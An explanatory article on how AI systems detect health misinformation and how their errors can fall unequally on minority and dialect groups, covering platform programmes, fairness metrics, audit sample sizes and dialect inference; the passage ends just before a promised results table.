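# Bias in AI systems that detect health misinformation, and its effects on minority groups

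## How do AI systems detect health misinformation, and why might they be biased?

Health misinformation is a health claim that is false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time, whatever the speaker's intent. A parent who repeats a false rumour in good faith spreads misinformation, and so does a seller of fake cures. People post far more than human checkers can read, so social media companies, fact-checking organisations and researchers use detectors to help find such claims. Detectors are machine-learning systems that score, rank or label posts or claims as likely health misinformation.

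Detectors' mistakes may affect some groups more than others. A system might miss false posts in a language its developers had few examples of, or flag accurate posts because of how they are phrased. Either mistake could hurt an underserved community, one with poorer access to health care or reliable health information than the general population. In research on health misinformation, this concern dates back to the Covid-19 pandemic.

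### The steps of detection

Suppose someone posts on Facebook: "A nurse told my aunt the measles shot actually gives you measles. We're skipping it." The claim about the shot is common but false.

Before anyone can check a health claim, a system has to find the post and separate the checkable part (such as "the shot gives you measles") from the rest, such as a family story. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built one of the largest pipelines for this work. According to Catanalello and Sanders (2025), writing for PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet that took part, Meta identified possible misinformation from user feedback, how fast a post was spreading and how people responded to it. During major news events, Meta also searched by keyword, which it used to group posts about Covid-19.

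The system next scores each claim for check-worthiness, or how much it deserves a fact-checker's attention. "The measles shot gives you measles" should score high, because evidence can settle it and someone who believes it may refuse a vaccine, while "I hate needles" should score low. In Meta's programme, the software only proposed candidates, and the fact-checkers chose among them by their own editorial standards.

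Widely shared claims have often circulated before, so the system compares them with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. A typical matching tool turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have similar meanings, and then looks for close matches. If the measles post closely matches an old fact-check, the system can apply the old verdict to it. Much of these systems' reach comes from matching. Meta's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (2020) reports that the company put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of Covid-19 content in April 2020, based on around 7,500 articles, which is more than 6,000 labels per article. A mistaken verdict or a loose match can therefore be repeated across thousands of posts. A rumour that no fact-checker has written about gets no labels.

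If nothing matches, a person or an automated detector has to assess whether the claim is true. PolitiFact's journalists use primary sources, interviews and public data. An automated detector may rely on the post's wording alone, or retrieve medical evidence and compare the claim with it.

The last step is to act on posts found to be false. When a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta attached a label linking to the fact-check, notified people who had shared the post and ranked it lower so that fewer users saw it. The poster could appeal. Only Meta could remove posts, which it did under separate rules. Meta (2022) told its Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews its moderation, that in 2022 these rules covered 80 distinct false claims about Covid-19 and vaccines. Meta's current *Misinformation* policy still provides for removing the claim that a vaccine causes the disease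 it is meant to prevent. It lets users write that the Covid-19, flu or malaria vaccine does not stop people catching the disease, but makes no such exception for the polio vaccine.

### Who uses these systems in late 2026

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the fact-checking programme in the United States. The decision ended contracts with ten US partners and left similar arrangements in about 119 countries unchanged. One of Zuckerberg's arguments was that even if complex moderation systems accidentally censor only 1% of posts, that affects millions of people. Catanalello and Sanders pointed out that the fact-checking programme did not remove posts.

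American users now get Community Notes, a scheme Meta modelled on the one at X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short corrections, and a note appears only after raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. This affects the measles post because each copy of a post needs its own note and its own round of ratings, whereas a fact-check label spreads automatically to duplicates (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Notes also do not reduce a post's reach. In about a year and a half, US contributors produced just over 50,000 published notes. In the European Union, where fact-checking continues, Meta put fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025 alone.

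The comparison is rough because the EU is a bigger market and Mündges knows of no equivalent figure for the old US programme. Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day as it did under fact-checking. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two accounts is that Meta is counting individual fact-checks and leaving out the copies that matching used to catch.

Meta's Community Notes programme leaves some false health claims without a note. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked for notes on the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% for X's programme, and the posts without a note included a false video about a children's vaccine. One bureau's choice of posts is a narrow sample, and Meta replied that its programme is young, but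 a gap that wide suggests that volunteers and professionals are looking at different claims.

Meta may also replace fact-checking with Community Notes outside the United States. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, where professional fact-checking continues during the test. Meta hopes notes will end the need for fact-checking there, but it gave no date. The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because they often rely on fact-checks, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

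On X, software now does much of the work volunteers used to do. X opened note-writing to AI accounts in September 2025. Over the next seven months, 24 of them wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of all notes submitted, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study from the US think tank R Street. Their share of the notes that readers see is much larger. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found that it rose from about 11% in December to roughly 18% in early January. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator figures that Mündges cites. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reported in October that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but whoever sets up the bots increasingly chooses what to correct. Indicator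 observed that the languages and topics these accounts cover reflect their set-up, which raises the same concern about bias as earlier detection systems.

Automation is attractive for checking health claims because crowdsourced systems leave many notes without a verdict. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 48,295 English-language health notes from X and found that the crowd had judged only 13.12% helpful or unhelpful. The rest were still waiting for ratings. Their own system uses language-model agents to analyse a post's claims, search the web for evidence and either write a note or abstain, which took under two minutes on average. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the system's notes to the human-written ones in 89.6% of cases. In a blind check, the judge's overall preferences agreed with those of a human majority 91% of the time. Because the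 study included only English notes, its results don't show how well such a system would work in Spanish or Haitian Creole.

Users also ask chatbots questions directly. Grok, the chatbot built into X, answers queries about posts in public, so someone scrolling past a thread on vaccine safety may see a verdict they didn't ask for. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this, along with early experiments in which language models reorder a user's feed to favour accurate content. It adds that platforms have withdrawn the data access researchers once used to study how content spreads, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who gets which correction. Other researchers are testing language models as fact-checkers on particular health topics. *RELIANCE* (2026), which covers reproductive health posts, cites the retreat from human fact-checking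 at Meta and elsewhere as one reason such tests matter more now.

### How a detector learns

AI systems learn to detect health misinformation from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect thousands of claims or posts, each with a label such as "true" or "false" from an annotator, who may be a person or a language model. The system predicts a label, compares it with the annotator's and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, developers test it on examples they had held back. By then, the system has learned which patterns of text went with which label. Those patterns may reflect whether a claim is true, or only something that tended to appear alongside true or false claims.

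The simplest detectors count words. A common version gives every word *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, multiplies it by the number of times *n<sub>i</sub>* the word occurs, adds everything up with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)</sup>)

Words that occurred mostly in false posts get positive weights, which raise the score. The method takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it ignores word order, so "The shot gives you measles, not immunity" and "The shot gives you immunity, not measles" get the same score because they contain the same words.

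Fine-tuned language models handle this better. A model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, first trains on a huge body of general text by predicting missing words, and so learns to represent each word according to its context. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled health claims. Kolluri, Liu and Murthy (2022), in *COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, compared training on Covid-19 claims, on general fact-checks and on both. Pretrained language models did best with the Covid-19 claims alone, while other kinds of model did best with both. Accuracy reached 96.55% on one outside test set and 94.56% on another. Crowdsourced human votes alone were only 73% accurate, but combining them with the model's predictions raised accuracy further.

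Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, can detect health misinformation without labelled health examples. A developer describes the task in ordinary words, and the model returns a verdict with an explanation, often after searching the web. This makes detection less dependent on a particular training set, but the model's general training text and the sources it finds still shape the answer.

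The labels themselves have a history. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe three widely used collections in *Combating Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2022), a survey of the field:

| Training set | What it holds | Where the judgements come from |
|---|---|---|
| CoAID | 4,251 Covid-19 news items, with the social media activity around them | Fact-checking websites such as PolitiFact |
| PUBHEALTH | About 11,800 public health claims | Journalists, who also wrote an explanation for each |
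| HealthVer | About 14,000 pairings of a health claim with a piece of scientific evidence | Annotators, who marked whether the evidence supports the claim |

CoAID and PUBHEALTH therefore reflect the priorities of fact-checkers and journalists. A rumour that circulates only in places few of them monitor is unlikely to appear in either dataset. Chen and colleagues list 13 health datasets, 12 of which are in English only. The "true" examples can also be a weakness. Kolluri, Liu and Murthy took their false items from fact-checks but retrieved their true ones automatically, and a model can do well on such a dataset partly by recognising which kind of source an item came from.

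### False positives, false negatives and dialect

A detector usually gives each post a score and flags those above a threshold that its operator chooses. It can produce false positives, where it flags an accurate post as misinformation, and false negatives, where it fails to flag a false post.

In an invented example, a detector scores three posts and flags any that score above a set threshold. A false rumour about measles scores 0.82. "Natural infection gives you safer immunity than vaccination", which is also false but worded like a health leaflet, scores 0.58. "My son ran a fever after his measles shot, and the doctor said that's normal" is accurate and scores 0.64. A threshold of 0.7 catches the rumour but misses the false claim about immunity. Lowering it to 0.5 catches both but also flags the parent's accurate post. No threshold sorts all three correctly, because the accurate post scores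 higher than one of the false ones. The operator has to choose between the risk of missing false posts and the risk of flagging accurate ones, and a platform that fears accusations of censorship will choose differently from a health agency during an outbreak.

Dialect can complicate this further. A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own regular patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many, though not all, Black Americans. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that dominates US schooling, news and most training data. An AAE speaker might write, "My son be running a fever after his shots, doctor said that's normal." In AAE grammar, the "be" marks something that happens regularly. The post is as accurate as its SAE version, but a detector trained on little AAE, or on AAE mostly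 from posts labelled false, might score it 0.74 and the SAE version 0.64. At a threshold of 0.7, only the AAE post would get a warning label. This example is hypothetical, and testing is needed to establish whether real detectors behave this way.

### Where the concern comes from

*From Artificial Intelligence Bias to Inequality in the Time of COVID-19* (2021), by Luengo-Oroz, Bullock and colleagues, mostly from UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' initiative on AI and big data, is mainly about AI in diagnosis, treatment and epidemic modelling, but a short part near the end covers misinformation. The team argues that vulnerable groups often meet false claims in private or interpersonal channels and in local languages or dialects, so fact-checkers struggle to find the claims and to get corrections to the people who heard them. They add that AI projects had focused on sources that were easy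 to mine, such as Facebook, Twitter and online news, although radio or television may be the main source of information in the developing world. The projects had also favoured widely spoken languages such as English, Spanish and Arabic over regional ones for which language tools might not exist.

Luengo-Oroz and colleagues drew on other people's research about how misinformation spreads and who believes it, and inferred what automated checking would probably miss. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it by running a detector on posts from different groups and comparing its errors.

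A year later, Chen and colleagues raised the point in a technical survey, warning that the "intrinsic bias of AI itself" may cause health misinformation to spread disproportionately among minority groups and so worsen health inequalities. The only source they cite for this is the 2021 article, in which Luengo-Oroz and colleagues made a slightly different claim. Their passage on misinformation mainly describes a gap in coverage. A detector that worked equally well in every dialect would still miss misinformation in a private chat group or on a Hausa radio station if nobody used it there. "Intrinsic bias" suggests a fault in the model, which would cause higher error rates on some groups' posts and could persist even if the detector covered every channel.

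Chen and colleagues don't report error rates by group either, and they list fairness among the properties of health misinformation detectors that need further study. Both works focus on false claims that detectors miss and don't discuss accurate posts that get warning labels, such as a parent's post about a fever.

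## How can unequal errors be measured?

An audit compares a system's errors or outcomes across groups. To check Chen and colleagues' warning about minority groups, an auditor could run a detector on posts that medical experts have judged accurate or false, then count its mistakes for each group. The auditor first has to decide whose group membership to use when sorting the mistakes.

### Author, audience or subject

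A health post involves the person who wrote it, the people who read it and the people it is about. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) calls these the sources, seekers and subjects of information, terms borrowed from the information scientist Kay Mathiesen. Most research on algorithmic fairness deals with simpler cases such as hiring, where each record describes one applicant and the decision affects that applicant.

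For example, a non-Somali man in Minneapolis might falsely claim, in an English post read by some Somalis, that Somali children started a measles outbreak. If a detector misses the post, an audit that groups errors by author counts the error under the man's group, although the post damages the reputation of Somali families. A detector could therefore have the same error rates for Somali and non-Somali authors and still miss a much larger share of false claims about Somalis than about other groups. By contrast, if Somali parents wrote and shared a vaccine rumour in Somali, the authors and readers would belong to the same community.

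Each kind of audit also needs its own data. Software can often identify which group a post is about by searching the text for the group's name. Identifying the author's group is easy for some accounts, such as that of the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision, but hard for most individual users, and Neumann and colleagues warn that guessing users' gender can harm transgender people. An audit by audience needs records of who saw which posts. Platforms hold those records and, as DeVerna and colleagues noted, have withdrawn much of the access outside researchers once had.

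A count of missed posts can misrepresent the effect on audiences, because one missed post may reach 20 people and another 20,000. In *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023), Neumann and Wolczynski examine how the reduction in exposure to misinformation differs among communities. Suppose fact-checking cuts the number of false health posts that a typical English speaker sees each month from 100 to 60, and the number that a typical Somali speaker sees from 100 to 90. English speakers then get four times the benefit, regardless of the detector's error rates for different groups of authors.

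### From counts to rates

The arithmetic is the same whichever group the auditor chooses. In an invented example, group A wrote 90,000 posts and group B wrote 10,000, and 10% of each group's posts are false. The detector catches 85% of A's false posts and 70% of B's. It flags 5% of A's accurate posts and 10% of B's.

| Count or measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged (true positives) | TP | 7,650 | 700 |
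| False posts missed (false negatives) | FN | 1,350 | 300 |
| Accurate posts flagged (false positives) | FP | 4,050 | 900 |
| Accurate posts left alone (true negatives) | TN | 76,950 | 8,100 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 15% | 30% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| Share of all posts flagged | (TP + FP) / all posts | 13% | 16% |

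The detector gets 93.4% of all posts right, but this figure mostly reflects its results for group A, which wrote nine posts in ten. If the detector missed every one of B's false posts, overall accuracy would fall only to 92.7%, and a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) notes that audits in other fields have repeatedly found large gaps between groups in systems with good overall accuracy. It adds that fairness audits of content moderation had covered only text, which leaves out false health claims in images and video.

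Precision is the share of flags that are correct. About two-thirds of the flags on A's posts are correct, compared with less than half of those on B's. A reader who learned to trust the flags by seeing A's posts would be wrong to trust them on B's.

Researchers turn these rates into conditions that a fair system should meet. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, under which both error rates are the same for every group:

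FPR<sub>A</sub> = FPR<sub>B</sub> and FNR<sub>A</sub> = FNR<sub>B</sub>

The example fails on both counts. To express the failure as one number, an auditor can take the larger of the two gaps, as Tomar does in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Here that is the gap in false negative rates, which is 15 percentage points. This number does not show that B's accurate posts are also twice as likely as A's to get a label.

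Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that covers only one of the errors. Researchers apply the term to different errors, so two auditors could both report equal opportunity after testing opposite ones. Hardt and colleagues apply it to people who deserve a good outcome. For example, borrowers who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The good outcome for the author of an accurate post is that the detector leaves it alone, so equal opportunity would mean FPR<sub>A</sub> = FPR<sub>B</sub>. Neumann and colleagues apply the term to false posts that escape scrutiny, so in their usage it means FNR<sub>A</sub> = FNR<sub>B</sub>.

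Demographic parity requires the detector to flag the same share of each group's posts, accurate or not:

Pr(flagged | A) = Pr(flagged | B)

where Pr(flagged | A) is the probability that the detector flags a post by group A. An auditor can check this without knowing which posts are true, so it is cheap. Hardt and colleagues consider it seriously flawed. A detector could meet it by carefully picking out A's false posts and flagging B's at random, so long as the totals matched. And if one group really did post more misinformation, a perfect detector would fail.

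Each of these rates can describe one step of detection or the whole process. If the check-worthiness step passes on 90% of A's false posts and 80% of B's, and the next step catches the same percentages of the posts it receives, the whole system catches 81% of A's false posts and 64% of B's. The 10-point gap at each step becomes a 17-point gap overall. Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend checking errors at every step.

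### When base rates differ

In the example, both groups had the same base rate, the share of a group's posts that are misinformation. Now suppose the detector still catches 85% of false posts and flags 5% of accurate ones in both groups, but only 2% of B's posts are false. Of B's 10,000 posts, 200 are false, of which the detector flags 170, and 9,800 are accurate, of which it flags 490. Precision stays at 65.4% for A but falls to 25.8% for B. About three in four of B's flagged posts are accurate, even though the detector satisfies equalised odds.

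The problem became prominent in an argument over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, a condition called predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be true. If *p* is a group's base rate, then for any classifier

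FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

The middle term is the number of wrong flags for each right one. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

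By the same formula, raising B's precision to 65.4% while still catching 85% of false posts would require the detector to flag only about 0.9% of B's accurate posts, compared with 5% of A's. Precision and false negative rates can therefore both be equal across the two groups, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but their false positive rates would then differ. Better detection of false posts would not remove the conflict by itself. With a 5% false positive rate, a detector that caught all 200 of B's false posts would still have a precision of only 29% for B.

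Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. The detector with equal error rates flags 13% of A's posts and 6.6% of B's. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports a proof that equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if base rates are equal or the predictor is useless.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

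- Calibration: among posts with a score of 0.7, 70% are false, in each group separately.
- Balance for false posts: the average score of false posts is the same in both groups.
- Balance for accurate posts: the average score of accurate posts is the same in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. Let *x* be the average score of false posts and *y* the average score of accurate ones, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. If this holds for two different values of *p*, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means that every false post scores 1 and every accurate post scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions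 are nearly perfect.

These results limit what an auditor can infer from a gap in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score used on two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 26.7% in the group with the higher base rate and 9.3% in the other, although a given score indicates the same probability in both. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates, because they conflict with calibration whenever base rates differ.

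That objection is strong when scores are calibrated. It doesn't justify scoring an accurate post about a child's fever 0.64 in SAE and 0.74 in AAE, since both versions make the same claim. An auditor can look for this problem by checking calibration within each group as well as the error rates. The theorems also don't justify the first detector's false positive rates of 10% for B and 5% for A. Both groups had a base rate of 10%, so equal results were mathematically possible.

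An auditor may not know the base rates, but can estimate them from posts that fact-checkers have reviewed. However, fact-checkers don't choose posts at random. If they mostly review a group's suspicious posts, the estimated base rate for that group will be too high.

### Which measure fits which harm

Since one detector can't usually satisfy every condition, the choice of measure should depend on the harm in question.

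| Possible harm | Whose groups to compare | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts get warning labels or lose reach | Authors | False positive rate |
| People read false claims without a warning | Audiences | False negative rate, weighted by views |
| False claims about a community go unchallenged | Subjects | False negative rate |
| Labels are unreliable, or reviewers waste time on accurate posts | Authors | Precision |
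| The system can't find evidence relevant to a community's questions | Audiences | Recall, the share of relevant evidence that it finds |

The right measure also depends on what a flag does. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to direct help to people, so a high score brings a benefit rather than a penalty. Detectors can do either. A flag that lowers a post's reach penalizes its author, while a high check-worthiness score may bring a community a fact-check it needs. Equal flagging rates would mean different things in these two cases.

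Neumann and colleagues also consider people who supply evidence, such as users who report posts and fact-checkers who assess them. An auditor could compare how often reports from different communities lead to a fact-check, which none of the error rates above measures.

### Small samples

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows each group's rates exactly. A real audit estimates them from a sample, and the sample from a minority group may be tiny. If a detector flags a share *r* of *n* accurate posts, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

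1.96 × √[*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*]

If a detector's false positive rate for group B is 10%, measured on 40 posts, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The Wilson interval, a method that works better for small samples, gives a range of about 4% to 23%. Group A's rate of 5% falls inside both ranges, so 40 posts are too few to establish whether the detector treats B worse than A or equally. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many posts.

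The useful sample is also smaller than the total number of posts, because the false positive rate is calculated only from accurate posts and the false negative rate only from false ones. If group B wrote 2% of the 2,000 posts in a test set, and 10% of group B's posts are false, the set contains 36 accurate posts and four false ones by group B. The group's measured false negative rate can then only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Reposts reduce the useful sample further, because 40 copies of one rumour give an auditor little more information than a single post.

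An audit needs many examples to confirm a small gap in performance. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) considered a hypothetical system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and does better on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. He calculated that an auditor would need at least 11,903 examples to say with 95% confidence that a 5-point gap was real. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing this bias, had 3,160 examples, enough to confirm only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

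Ethayarajh's figure is deliberately cautious. It uses a bound that holds for any pattern of errors, and it assumes the largest possible variance. By the usual formula, about 210 accurate posts from each group are enough to distinguish observed rates of 5% and 10%. An audit with 40 posts from one group would be too small even by that looser standard.

Tomar leaves out any group with fewer than 25 examples, which avoids the most extreme estimates. But with 25 posts, the margin of error on a 10% rate is still about 12 percentage points, and a minimum size also removes the smallest minorities from the results. Tomar found another source of noise in audits of predictions based on US census data. In 58.4% of cases, changing only the random seed between two runs, which also changed the people sampled, changed which subgroup fared worst. Auditors should therefore report how much a gap changes when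 they repeat the audit.

### Working out who speaks which dialect

Platforms rarely know their users' race or dialect, and users may not want to tell them. Many auditors therefore infer dialect from the text. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built a model for identifying African American English that later researchers have used for this purpose.

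The team started with 59.2 million tweets from 2013 with location data. For each tweet, they recorded the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the surrounding census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged these shares across each user's tweets. The averages describe the places a user tweets from and are only a rough guide to the user's own race or ethnicity.

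The model learns four vocabularies, one for each census category. It begins with the assumption that users draw words from the vocabularies in roughly the proportions of their neighbourhoods. It then goes through the tweets many times, reassigning each word to a vocabulary *k* with a probability proportional to

(how common the word is in vocabulary *k*) × (*N<sub>k</sub>* + 10*π<sub>k</sub>*) / (*N* + 10)

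Here *N* is the number of other words in the tweet, *N<sub>k</sub>* is how many of them currently belong to vocabulary *k*, and *π<sub>k</sub>* is that category's share of the user's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood therefore carries as much weight as ten words, about the length of an average tweet in the data. A spelling such as "iont" ("I don't"), which appears mostly in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, is assigned to the vocabulary linked to those neighbourhoods. The model can still identify a tweet in SAE from the same neighbourhood as SAE. Once trained, it can estimate from a post's text alone how much of the post comes from each vocabulary.

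Its results fit what linguists know about AAE. The habitual "be", as in "My son be running a fever", was about 12 times as common in the tweets of users whom the model linked to AAE as in those of users whom it linked to white neighbourhoods. Still, an auditor who relies on the model can go wrong in several ways:

- Race and dialect are different things. Some people who use AAE aren't Black, as *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) stresses. An audit with these labels compares dialects and can't show how a detector treats Black users who write in SAE.
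- The training tweets were casual conversation. Blodgett and colleagues removed tweets with links or at least three hashtags, as well as those from accounts with 1,000 or more followers. Someone who shares a vaccine article with a comment may write differently.
- Very high scores can be misleading. Typical AAE grammar was most common in tweets that scored between 70% and 80% and became rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.
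- The "Asian" vocabulary absorbed Spanish and other foreign words and tracked the Asian share of neighbourhoods only weakly. It can't support an audit of errors on Asian Americans' posts.

Mislabelling can push a measured gap in either direction. If a fifth of the posts labelled as B's really came from A, a true false positive rate of 10% for B would show up as 9%. An auditor who keeps only the posts with the highest AAE scores may instead overstate the gap, because it may be larger on the most distinctive posts than on ordinary ones. Posts can also be lost before the audit starts. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular language-identification tool classed 13.2% of the AAE-linked tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-linked ones. Nearly all the rejected tweets they checked by hand were in English.

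A harder problem is that the dialect model and the detector may be reacting to the same words. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) list this as a limit of their audit, and add that they had no record of authors' actual race and that the dialect model tends to miss people who switch between dialects. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a study of hate speech detection, found that removing profanity cut the share of AAE samples that classifiers flagged by roughly 20 to 30%. An auditor who compared only the totals would have attributed that part of the gap to dialect as a whole. For health posts, topic could cause the same confusion. If AAE speakers in a sample wrote more about vaccines and SAE speakers more about diets, a detector that was simply worse on vaccines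 would appear biased against AAE.

### Rewriting posts in another dialect

An auditor can keep the topic constant by rewriting the same post in a different dialect. *FuzzE* (Rios, 2020) automates this for datasets that contain only Standard American English. It turns each labelled post into simulated African American English, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the errors.

Rios tried three ways of rewriting. One translates the post into French and back into English with a model trained on AAE tweets. Another finds the most similar real AAE tweet and uses that instead. The last keeps the original post but swaps in the words that mark the other tweet's style. To score a classifier, FuzzE adds up how far each group's rate lies from the overall rate:

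false positive equality difference = |FPR − FPR<sub>SAE</sub>| + |FPR − FPR<sub>AAE</sub>|

A matching formula covers false negatives. If the rates in the earlier worked example belonged to SAE and AAE posts, the overall false positive rate would be 5.5% and the score would be 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 points. With two groups, the score always equals the gap between their rates, but it doesn't show which group has the higher rate.

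To test FuzzE, Rios trained 100 versions of an offensive-language classifier on each of two datasets, ranked them by fairness on the simulated AAE, and compared that ranking with their ranking on real AAE tweets. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was 0.27 and 0.33 for false positives and 0.53 and 0.49 for false negatives. FuzzE could therefore help a developer choose among many candidate systems, but the agreement is too weak to establish how large one detector's gap is. The comparison is also limited because Rios inferred which tweets were AAE, using a classifier trained on Blodgett and colleagues' labels.

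Rewriting a tweet can also change its correct label. When a human annotator checked 600 of the rewritten tweets, the original label still fit between 70% and 91% of them, depending on the method and dataset. The rewriting often dropped offensive words, so Rios added them back at the end. Without that step, the false positive ranking on one dataset was closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct order.

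Health claims would be harder to rewrite without changing whether they are true. Rios accepts some changes of subject, such as replacing the Backstreet Boys with Britney Spears in a tweet, because they don't affect whether the tweet is offensive. But replacing "flu" with "measles" in "You need a new flu shot every year" turns standard advice into a false claim. A list of words can't correct such changes, so someone with medical knowledge would have to compare each rewritten claim with the original.

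Language models now write more fluently than the systems Rios used, but their AAE is not necessarily authentic. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) counted grammatical features and found that models tended to use too few of them and to add stereotyped content. Testing a detector on such text could overstate its bias if the text is exaggerated, or understate it if the text is too close to SAE.

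Human reviewers can catch some of this. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), annotators compared pairs of machine-written continuations of real AAE posts. They judged which continuation better kept the writer's style and whether either sounded exaggerated, forced or like a stereotype. The same questions would work for rewritten health posts.

Even a perfect rewrite shows only whether wording changes a detector's decision. An audit of real posts also captures differences in topics, sources and rumours, which affect how often the detector is wrong. Rios recommends rewriting for screening systems cheaply, and advises anyone whose system could harm minorities to collect real posts from those groups and have people label them.

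## What makes a detector err more on some groups' posts?

A gap between two groups' error rates may come from the posts that developers collected, the labels they attached, the patterns the model learned, the evidence it looks up, or the medical standard behind the labels. Studies of health posts and news have shown that most of these can cause errors. Few checked whether the errors were more common for one group's posts, so the link to minority groups is often an inference.

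### Which posts developers collect

Developers often gather training posts by keyword. *Vax-Culture* (2023) collected English-language tweets about vaccines by searching for "vaccine", "vaccines", "vaccination", "vacc", "vax", "vaxx" and "vaxxed". Posts that mention only a "shot" or a "jab", such as the rumour that "the measles shot actually gives you measles", contain none of those words, so a detector that used this collection would be trained on few of them. That would hurt a group whose members preferred the missing words. Speakers of some dialects plausibly do, but confirming it would require counting which words each group uses.

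Fact-check archives narrow the collection further. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation*, started with 10,381 Covid-19 claims that fact-checkers had found false or misleading. To find the most English tweets, they picked 90 claims to search for on Twitter, all in English and seen in the UK or US.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy drops when the training data doesn't cover a claim. They trained four language models to sort tweets into misinformation, debunking and everything else. When tweets about the same claim could appear in both the training set and the test set, the models were right 79 to 81% of the time. When every claim in the test was new to them, accuracy fell to between 63 and 66%, because the models had partly learned to recognise particular rumours. A community whose rumours rarely reach fact-checkers would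 face the lower accuracy, although the experiment did not compare communities.

Posts can also vanish after collection. Many datasets store only tweet IDs, so people who use the dataset later can retrieve only the tweets that are still online. Sepulvado and Burke-Garcia (2024), in *AI and Misinformation on Social Media*, point out that some people may be more likely than others to delete their posts, for instance after a public outcry. They give no figures on which groups delete more.

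### Too few ordinary posts

A detector has to learn to recognise ordinary conversation as well as misinformation, and a few thousand labelled examples can't cover everything people talk about. In *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023) use the term "anticontent" for the huge and varied range of content that isn't misinformation. Their audit relies on the fact that nobody could spread Covid-19 misinformation before Covid-19 existed. If a Covid-19 detector flags a comment from before then, it has made a mistake, and no annotator has to check the comment to confirm it.

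Researchers fine-tuned BERT on each of four Covid-19 datasets. A fifth dataset had only 61 misinformation tweets left when they downloaded it, probably too few to train a model. They then ran each model on a million random YouTube comments posted before 12 December 2019 on the channels of four US cable news networks. The F1 score in the table combines precision with the share of misinformation found, and 100 is perfect.

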